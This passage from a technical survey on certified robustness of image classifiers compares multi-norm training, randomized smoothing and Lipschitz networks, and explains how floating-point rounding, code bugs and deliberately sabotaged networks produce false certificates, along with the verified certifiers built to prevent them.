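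The benefit nearly disappears at smaller radii. With radii of 2/255 in l-infinity, 0.25 in l2 and 0.5 in l1, CURE-Scratch reached a union accuracy of 61.2% on CIFAR-10, and plain l-infinity training reached 60.3%, a difference of nine images. Every image certified in l-infinity on the l-infinity-trained network was also certified in l2 and l1. Mao and colleagues obtained 63.6% in l-infinity at 2/255 by tuning SABR more carefully, so a well-tuned single-norm network might match or beat CURE at these radii.

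### The comparison with Lipschitz networks

Jiang and colleagues also state that their l2 training outperforms the best deterministic l2 defence. They compare it with the network in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, 2023), which uses Lipschitz-controlled layers and was trained with generated images. On CIFAR-10, Jiang and colleagues' certified accuracy was 71.2% against Hu's 69.5% at radius 0.25, and 56.6% against 52.2% at radius 0.5.

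The lead at radius 0.25 is within the sampling error of 1,000 images, and it disappears against newer networks. The largest LipNeXt has 81.7% certified accuracy at radius 0.14 and 68.6% at 0.28, and linear interpolation gives about 71.6% at 0.25.

The result at radius 0.5 compares better with LipNeXt's. LipNeXt reaches 55.8% certified accuracy at radius 0.42, so it can't exceed that at 0.5 and is probably several points lower. However, its clean accuracy is 92.7%, compared with 78.6% for the l2-trained network of Jiang and colleagues. LipNeXt also certifies an image with a single run, while Jiang and colleagues' network needs a branch-and-bound verifier.

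This comparison concerns the network trained only for l2, which has zero union accuracy in the main experiment. The multi-norm networks reach at most 34.0% l2 certified accuracy at radius 0.5, far below either Lipschitz network.

### The convex hull of two balls

An earlier method, MMR-Universal, obtains an l2 guarantee without measuring an l2 distance. It relies on the fact that a ReLU network is linear within each of its regions. If no face of the region around an image x, and no decision boundary calculated from that region, cuts either the l1 ball of radius ρ1 or the l-infinity ball of radius ρ∞ around x, then each of these surfaces has both balls on one side. Because the surfaces are flat, the convex hull of the balls, which is the smallest convex set containing both, lies on that side too. The prediction therefore holds throughout the hull, which is much larger than the union of the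 two balls.

The dual norm rule shows how large an l2 ball fits inside. Measure positions from x and write one of the flat surfaces as w·z = m, with m positive. Its distances from x are

m/‖w‖∞ in l1, m/‖w‖2 in l2 and m/‖w‖1 in l-infinity.

The sum of the squared weights is at most the largest absolute weight times the sum of the absolute weights, so ‖w‖2² ≤ ‖w‖∞ · ‖w‖1. If the l1 distance is at least ρ1 and the l-infinity distance is at least ρ∞, then

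‖w‖2² ≤ (m/ρ1) · (m/ρ∞), and therefore m/‖w‖2 ≥ √(ρ1·ρ∞).

Croce and Hein prove an exact formula for the l2 radius, ρ1/√(ρ1/ρ∞ − α + α²), where α is the fractional part of ρ1/ρ∞. For an l1 radius ρ1 of 1 and an l-infinity radius ρ∞ of 8/255, the exact formula gives 0.1774, compared with 0.1771 from √(ρ1ρ∞).

The union alone guarantees a much smaller l2 radius. On a CIFAR-10 image, changing one value by 8/255 and each of the other 3,071 values by 0.0003 gives a point on the edge of both balls, at an l2 distance of only 0.036. The hull gives an l2 radius about five times as large, but that radius is valid only where the network is linear, because a curved or bent decision boundary could reach the nearby point without entering either ball. If a verifier proves the two radii across many linear regions, they guarantee an l2 radius of only 0.036.

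Even an l2 radius of 0.177 is far below CURE's target of 0.5. Reaching 0.5 alongside an l-infinity radius of 8/255 would require an l1 radius of about 8.

MMR-Universal trains the network to keep walls and decision boundaries away from the training images. For each image, it adds a penalty of max(0, 1 − distance/γ), where γ is a target distance, for the nearest walls and for all the decision boundaries. It applies this penalty separately to l1 and l-infinity distances. The number of walls penalized starts at 20% of the number of hidden units and later falls to 5%. Pushing back many walls enlarges the region faster than pushing back only the nearest, and also affects neighbouring regions.

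Moving the boundaries of the linear regions away from the data also keeps ReLUs stable, which makes ordinary verifiers more effective. Croce and Hein computed their final certificates with Wong and Kolter's dual network in all three norms, and also used mixed-integer programs for l-infinity. These programs can express the other norms, but the preprocessing that makes them fast enough worked only for l-infinity.

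| Dataset | l1, l2 and l-infinity radii | Clean | Union certified | Unbroken by attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1, 0.3, 0.1 | 97.0% | 79.2% | 87.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) | 1, 0.3, 0.1 | 81.4% | 47.1% | 56.5% |
| German traffic signs | 3, 0.2, 4/255 | 84.0% | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2, 0.1, 2/255 | 53.0% | 35.4% | 36.2% |

The robust figures cover the first 1,000 test images. On CIFAR-10, no other training method in the comparison exceeded 2.0%. The last two columns are close for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, so the verifiers found nearly all the robustness that existed. CURE's 61.2% at 2/255 is much higher than 35.4%, but CURE was tested on a larger l2 ball (radius 0.25 instead of 0.1) and a smaller l1 ball (radius 0.5 instead of 2).

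### Smoothing with two kinds of noise

Randomized smoothing can use different noise for different norms. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing*, designed separate noise families for l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks. Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds*, combined two kinds of noise in one classifier to cover l1 and l2 attacks, but not l-infinity attacks.

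Their classifier takes one vote under Gaussian noise and another under noise spread uniformly over a box. If each coordinate of the uniform noise lies between −λ and λ, and the leading class has probability p, the prediction holds within an l1 radius of 2λ(p − 1/2). The Gaussian vote gives σ·Φ⁻¹(p) in l2, and the same radius in l1. The program combines the votes as follows:

- if they agree, it returns their class with the larger radius in each norm;
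- if one vote abstains, it uses the other;
- if both abstain or they disagree, it abstains.

On a CIFAR-10 network with about 45% clean accuracy, adding the uniform vote raised the average certified l1 radius from 0.769 to 0.823. (Misclassified images count as zero.) The average l2 radius stayed at 0.769. Uniform noise alone can certify much larger l1 radii. A classifier that used only uniform noise had an average l1 radius of 0.967 at 75.2% clean accuracy, while the combined classifier, whose uniform noise was a quarter as strong, had 0.577 at 74.5%.

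The combination rules also leave a gap in the guarantee. Suppose the uniform vote certifies a larger l1 radius than the Gaussian vote, and an attacker moves the image almost to the edge of the larger radius. The original class still leads the uniform vote, but perhaps by too little for the sampling test, so the uniform vote abstains. The Gaussian vote is now outside its own radius and may clearly favour another class, which the program then returns. Abstaining whenever either vote abstains would prevent this, but it would somewhat reduce clean accuracy.

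A second kind of noise adds little when randomized smoothing is used to certify a network against both l-infinity and l2 perturbations. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) states that smoothing's best l-infinity results still come from l2 certificates obtained with Gaussian noise and converted to l-infinity.

A single classifier smoothed with Gaussian noise can cover all of CURE's perturbation balls if its certified l2 radius is large enough. On CIFAR-10, a certified l2 radius of 1.74 covers an l-infinity radius of 8/255 and an l2 radius of 0.5. It also covers an l1 radius of 1, because an l1 ball lies inside the l2 ball of the same radius. The smoothing results of Xia and colleagues imply a certified accuracy between 21.1% and 29.8% at an l2 radius of 1.74. CURE's certified accuracies of 26.3% and 29.3% fall within this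 range.

For the smaller balls, an l2 certificate of 0.5 is enough. Smoothing with diffusion denoisers reaches 65.5% to 67.9% at that radius, above CURE's 61.2%, while SmoothAdv without extra training data reaches 57.6%. Jiang and colleagues dismiss smoothing as too computationally demanding for practical use, and CURE's certificates do have the advantage of no failure probability. But training for several norms has not yet achieved higher union accuracy than a single large l2 certificate.

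## When a certificate computed in floating point is wrong

The certificates in the earlier sections rest on theorems about real numbers, but computers run both networks and verifiers in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. A 32-bit floating-point number (float32) has 24 significant binary digits, so between 2^24 (16,777,216) and 2^25 it can represent only even integers. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 in float32 therefore gives 16,777,216.

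Suppose that a network's margin is the sum of four terms: 16,777,216, 1, −16,777,216 and −0.5. The exact total is 0.5, so the prediction holds. In float32, the sign depends on the order of addition:

| Order of addition | Float32 result |
|---|---|
| 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 − 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 + 1 − 0.5 | 0.5 |

In 64-bit arithmetic (float64), both orders give 0.5, but the same problem occurs with terms as large as 2^53. Ordinary networks rarely contain such large terms, so their rounding errors are much smaller and matter only when the margin is close to zero.

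A false certificate can come from any of three sources:

- *Rounding in the verifier*: the program's own bounds come out slightly too favourable.
- *A different deployed network*: the proof is correct for the exact function, but the running system computes another one.
- *Programming errors*: the code doesn't carry out the method that its authors proved sound.

### Rounding inside the verifier

A linear classifier's certified radius equals the exact distance to the decision boundary, so rounding it up even slightly makes the reported ball cross the boundary. According to Murray's *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) found adversarial examples between the true radius and the larger computed one.

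Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that disproved a complete verifier's robustness claims for a pretrained network. They also built a network for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results. They searched for inputs almost exactly at the tested distance from the boundary. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* points out that this search didn't produce adversarial examples within the certified radii of the original test images.

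Verifiers that call an optimisation solver also inherit the solver's numerical errors. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, tested several verifiers on a network that other researchers had built to trigger such errors. MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly, which all use optimisation, issued false certificates, but DeepPoly and β-CROWN did not.

Randomized smoothing can also fail because its theorem assumes continuous Gaussian noise, while a computer can only produce noise from a finite set of values. As an exaggerated example, suppose the program rounds its noise to three decimal places. Every noisy copy of the input 0.5 then has at most three decimals, while every noisy copy of 0.5005 has a 5 in the fourth place. If the base classifier returns A for the first kind of input and B for the second, every vote at 0.5 is for A and every vote at 0.5005 is for B.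 With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 samples, the usual formula certifies a radius of 0.95 around 0.5, although the prediction changes at a distance of 0.0005. The noise used in practice is much finer, and a normally trained network is unlikely to depend on the last digit. But the theorem's guarantee is supposed to cover every base classifier, including one from an untrusted source, and it no longer holds for all of them when the noise is rounded.

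### When the deployed network computes something else

If the network itself runs in float32, a certificate can still be wrong even when the verifier uses more precise arithmetic or outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Suppose a verifier adds the four terms above in the second order. Each step is exact, so its interval for the margin is the single point 0.5, and it certifies the prediction. If the deployed network adds the terms in the first order, its margin is −0.5.

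The order in which numbers are added can depend on the processor, the software library and the batch size. Szász and colleagues demonstrated this with MNIST networks containing a hidden component that changes the predictions when it detects a particular precision or order of addition. On the same graphics processor, one such network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in batches of ten and 0.11% one at a time.

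They then tried to verify these networks with ten verifier configurations, including versions of β-CROWN, DeepPoly and MIPVerify. All ten missed the hidden behaviour in the precision-sensitive network and in the hardest of the three order-sensitive networks. The precision-sensitive networks did fail in practice, but the hardest order-sensitive network never changed its predictions in any of the eight environments tested, so it shows a gap in the guarantee rather than an observed failure.

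These networks were sabotaged, but Murray also looked for failures in ordinary ones, using a formally verified certifier that computes in exact fractions. Lipschitz certificates usually understate the true radius, but this slack did not always absorb the network's rounding errors. Murray collected 30 false certificates for each of three float32 image classifiers, but at l2 radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, around inputs very close to the decision boundary. A search over 8-bit images found no false certificates for unmodified test images at the usual radii.

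The result changed when Murray altered the networks' constants so that large numbers would cancel, as in the four-term sum. The altered MNIST network kept 98.33% accuracy, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at an l2 radius of 0.3. For 24 of those, the search found an 8-bit image within the radius that the network classified differently. On CIFAR-10, the search refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9% of those issued. These counts are lower bounds because the search could miss counterexamples. Rounding during execution looks like a minor risk at ordinary radii when the network comes from a trusted source, but it is a serious risk otherwise, because a user can't detect the problem by checking accuracy or Lipschitz constants.

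Converting a network between file formats can also change the function it computes. Developers usually train a network in one framework and export it to another format for the verifier. George and colleagues list padding, attention masks, data layout and preprocessing among the details that can change during export. If they do, a certificate that is valid for the exported network may not hold for the deployed one.

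### Flaws in GloRo's code

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three flaws in the published code for GloRo, a Lipschitz-based training method. Two were bugs, which they reported to the developers, and floating-point rounding caused the third.

The most damaging bug was in the estimate of each layer's norm. To avoid dividing by zero, GloRo's code added 0.000000001 to the length of a vector before dividing by it. For a layer with very small weights, this addition could be larger than the length itself, and repeated divisions then made the estimated norm far too small. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network with no robust training and rescaled its layers without meaningfully changing what it computed. GloRo's code reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% for this network at an l2 radius of 1.58.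 Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, so the true robust accuracy was at most 13.2%.

The other bug was that the code certified a prediction at any radius if all classes had the same score, even though such an input lies exactly on the decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can search for such inputs, and Tobler and colleagues found some for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. In networks with extremely small weights, the rounding flaw made the program compute a Lipschitz constant of zero and certify everything.

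On networks trained normally with GloRo, the flaws barely changed the share of test images certified. The original code certified 95.76% of MNIST test images at radius 0.3, and the verified replacement certified 95.74%. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.141, the difference was 0.3 percentage points. The published GloRo figures are therefore probably close to correct, but the original code is not safe for checking a network supplied by someone else.

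### Power iteration and Gram iteration

Even without bugs, GloRo's norm estimates can be too low. For a weight matrix M, power iteration starts from a random vector v, repeatedly replaces it with MᵀMv, and computes the ratio ‖Mv‖2/‖v‖2. The spectral norm is the largest possible value of this ratio, so the ratio for any v cannot exceed it. If the estimate is too low, the Lipschitz constant is too small, and dividing the margin by that constant gives an l2 radius that is too large.

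Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. It uses the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. It also uses the fact that MᵀM has exactly the square of M's spectral norm. The program sets M_0 = M and M_(k+1) = M_kᵀM_k, and after n steps has

spectral norm of M ≤ (Frobenius norm of M_n)^(1/2^n).

The table compares the two methods on a matrix that doubles x1 and leaves x2 unchanged, so its spectral norm is 2. Power iteration starts from the vector (1, 2).

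| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.265 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.844 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.988 | 2.001 |
| 3 | 1.999 | 2.000002 |

Stopping power iteration at an estimate of 1.265 would inflate the certified radius by 58%. Starting it from (0, 1) would be worse, because that vector never changes direction and the estimate stays at 1. Small errors also multiply across layers, so underestimating the norms of ten layers by 1% each makes the radius about 11% too large.

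Stopping Gram iteration early makes the radius too small, which is safe. On the toy network, Gram iteration certifies an l2 radius of 0.707 with no steps, 0.841 with one and 0.917 with two, approaching the true value of 1. Power iteration happens to be exact on this network because the first layer stretches all directions equally.

This problem is specific to l2. In l-infinity, a layer's norm is the largest sum of absolute weights across any row of its weight matrix, which a program can compute directly, with rounding as the only source of error.

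### Hidden counterexamples and shared bugs

If a verifier reports a proof for a case with a known counterexample, the proof must be false. Zhou and colleagues used the 206 hidden counterexamples in SoundnessBench, described earlier, to test α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and two versions of Marabou.

Three tools gave false proofs in tests on cases with planted counterexamples. When splitting on activations, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both certified all ten planted cases in two networks with average pooling, a layer that averages small windows of an image. Both tools relied on the auto_LiRPA library, which assumed that the windows never overlap and gave wrong bounds when they did. The developers have since fixed the error. Marabou's 2023 version certified 29 planted cases in a tanh network and two vision transformers, possibly because of a problem in its interaction with an external solver. No tool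 gave a false proof for any of the plain convolutional or fully connected ReLU networks.

The pooling bug also shows why agreement between verifiers can mislead. Two leading tools gave the same wrong answer because they shared a library. In VNN-COMP, their agreement would have looked like confirmation unless another tool had found the counterexample.

Kaulen and colleagues included a version of SoundnessBench in the 2025 competition, and every instance in that version has a counterexample. The original benchmark also has instances without planted counterexamples, so developers can't assume that every proof is wrong. Both versions help find bugs, but passing them doesn't show that a verifier is sound. All the planted counterexamples lie in l-infinity balls, so the benchmark doesn't test the code that handles l2 perturbations.

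### Checking counterexamples in VNN-COMP 2026

Rounding can also make a valid counterexample look invalid, or an invalid one look valid. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it met the constraints to within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the problem, because a property can hold on the original region but fail on the slightly larger one that the tolerance allows.

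For example, the toy network's lowest margin in the l-infinity ball of radius 0.99999 is 0.00002, so the prediction holds. But a tolerance of 0.0001 on the input would also admit the point (1.00005, 0), where the margin is negative. One tool could then correctly prove the property while another returned a counterexample that is accepted only because of the tolerance.

In 2026 a counterexample's input had to lie in the original region, with no tolerance. The organisers checked the network's output on that input using a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks. If the output violated the property with no tolerance, the counterexample counted as correct and could be used to penalise a tool that had reported a proof. If the violation held only with a tolerance of up to 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still received full points, but the counterexample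 could not be used to penalise other tools.

This compromise protects correct proofs, but it can still reward a wrong answer. In the toy example, a tool that reported a failure and submitted (0.99999, 0) would earn full points, because the margin at that point is within 0.0001 of zero. The reference program also rounds, so a different version could classify a borderline case differently. Fixing the version makes the decision repeatable, but the result is still subject to rounding error.

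### An audit with mislabelled images

Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, tested certified models on images chosen to be difficult. They changed the labels of 1% of CIFAR-10's training images, the canaries, to a plausible wrong class and trained each model on the altered set. For each canary whose wrong label the model had learned, they then used an attack to try to make the model predict the original label.

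They tested a smoothed classifier with l2 certificates and a CROWN-IBP network with l-infinity certificates. The attack succeeded on 27% of the learned canaries for smoothing and 32% for CROWN-IBP, but never within a positive certified radius. The canaries had much smaller certified radii than ordinary images, with means of 0.061 versus 0.449 for smoothing and 0.0090 versus 0.0459 for CROWN-IBP. About 4.6% of the CROWN-IBP canaries had a radius of zero.

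A working certificate should give small radii for images whose predictions are easy to change, so the audit supports the certificates. The support is weak because the audit didn't search for rounding errors, and ordinary attacks can miss counterexamples. The audit also shows that an average radius reveals little about the most vulnerable images.

### Accounting for rounding

Outward rounding is the simplest way to protect a verifier from rounding errors in its own arithmetic. Each calculation returns an interval that contains the exact result, and the program uses the end that makes certification harder. PyRAT does this. Murray lists α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT among the tools that assume real arithmetic in the network and in their own calculations, so their proofs are least reliable when the computed bound is barely above zero.

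To cover the deployed network as well, a verifier must either follow its exact order of operations or allow for every order. Szász and colleagues expect any practical solution to need strong assumptions about the deployment environment. Murray's method needs fewer than they suggest, because a standard bound on the rounding error of a sum holds for every order. With u as the largest relative error of one operation, the error in adding n numbers is at most about

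(n − 1) · u · (sum of their absolute values).

For the four-term sum in float32, u is 2^−24 and the bound is about 6. The exact margin of 0.5 is smaller than that, so a verifier using this bound would correctly issue no certificate.

Murray applies such bounds layer by layer. A floating-point network has no useful Lipschitz constant, since rounding can make the output jump between two inputs that are almost identical. The certificate therefore uses the Lipschitz constant L of the exact margin and allows for rounding separately:

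computed margin at x − L·r − E_x − E_ball > 0

Here E_x bounds the rounding error in the margin at the image, and E_ball bounds it at every other input in the ball. The program also checks that no number in the calculation can overflow. If the network is available for testing before deployment, measurements from a float64 run tighten both error terms.

The table shows the resulting certified accuracy in percent, next to that of GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors. GPUPoly's l-infinity box lies inside the l2 ball, so it is easier to certify. GPUPoly's float32 column also omits some rounding errors, which favours GPUPoly in the comparison.

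| Dataset and l2 radius | Murray, exact network | Murray, float32 | Murray, float32 with measurements | GPUPoly, exact network | GPUPoly, float32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.25 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |

Certified accuracy falls most on CIFAR-10 because rounding errors grow with the norm of the input, while the required margin shrinks with the radius. The average CIFAR-10 input has a norm 207 times the radius. On a handwriting task with the same network design, where that ratio is 35, allowing for rounding lowered certified accuracy by less than one point. There was no loss in float64, and the method certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic.

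Murray's certificates take 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop. They cover standard float32 arithmetic but not hardware that combines or reorders operations in nonstandard ways. Another option is to deploy the network in fixed-point arithmetic, where rounding errors can be bounded, as Szász and colleagues note. Integer sums that don't overflow are exact in any order.

### Proving the program correct

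Careful arithmetic doesn't prevent programming errors. Tobler and colleagues therefore wrote their certifier in Dafny, a language whose compiler checks a program against a mathematical specification. They proved that whenever the program certifies an output, the exact network gives the same prediction throughout the l2 ball. The proof assumes a few standard facts about matrix norms. It rules out all three GloRo flaws, but it doesn't cover rounding in the deployed network, which is how Murray found counterexamples.

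The program computes in exact fractions, which is slow. It took 17 minutes to compute the norms of an MNIST network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network, after which each certificate took about 8 milliseconds. Murray's version does most of the norm calculation in float64 with a proved error bound, which reduced the 19 hours to 20 seconds. The theory behind that version is machine-checked, but the Python program is not.

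The Dafny program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms. Its certified accuracy of 35.95% on CIFAR-10 is less than half that of the best Lipschitz networks, mostly because of this restriction.

TorchLean, by George and colleagues, checks the result instead of the program that found it. A fast, unverified tool computes interval or linear bounds, and Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, verifies them against a precise definition of the network. A bug in the outside tool can make this check fail, but it can't produce a false certificate. TorchLean also defines float32 arithmetic explicitly. The routines that run on GPUs remain unverified, so a proof about the network's definition applies to the running network only if those routines implement the definition correctly.

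Proof-producing verifiers follow the same principle and return a proof that a separate program can check. For the toy network at an l-infinity radius of 0.9, the proof could list the three cases from branch and bound and the inequalities that settle each one. When both ReLUs are on, the margin is 2 − 2·x1, which is at least 0.2 because x1 ≤ 0.9. Such proofs can be very long for large networks. Zhou and colleagues also note that the approach works only for the verifier it was built into.

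Checking linear bounds can work for both norms. If the lower bound is linear with weights w and equals m at the image, the checker must verify that m > r·‖w‖1 for an l-infinity ball of radius r. For an l2 ball, it must verify that m > 0 and m² > r²·(w·w), which it can do in exact fractions without computing a square root. Outward rounding also works for either norm.

Of the certifiers tested here, those of Tobler and Murray directly cover only l2, and GPUPoly covers only l-infinity. Murray leaves an l-infinity version to future work. Until one exists, a user can get an l-infinity certificate by dividing the l2 radius by √d, where d is the input dimension, if the program rounds the result down.
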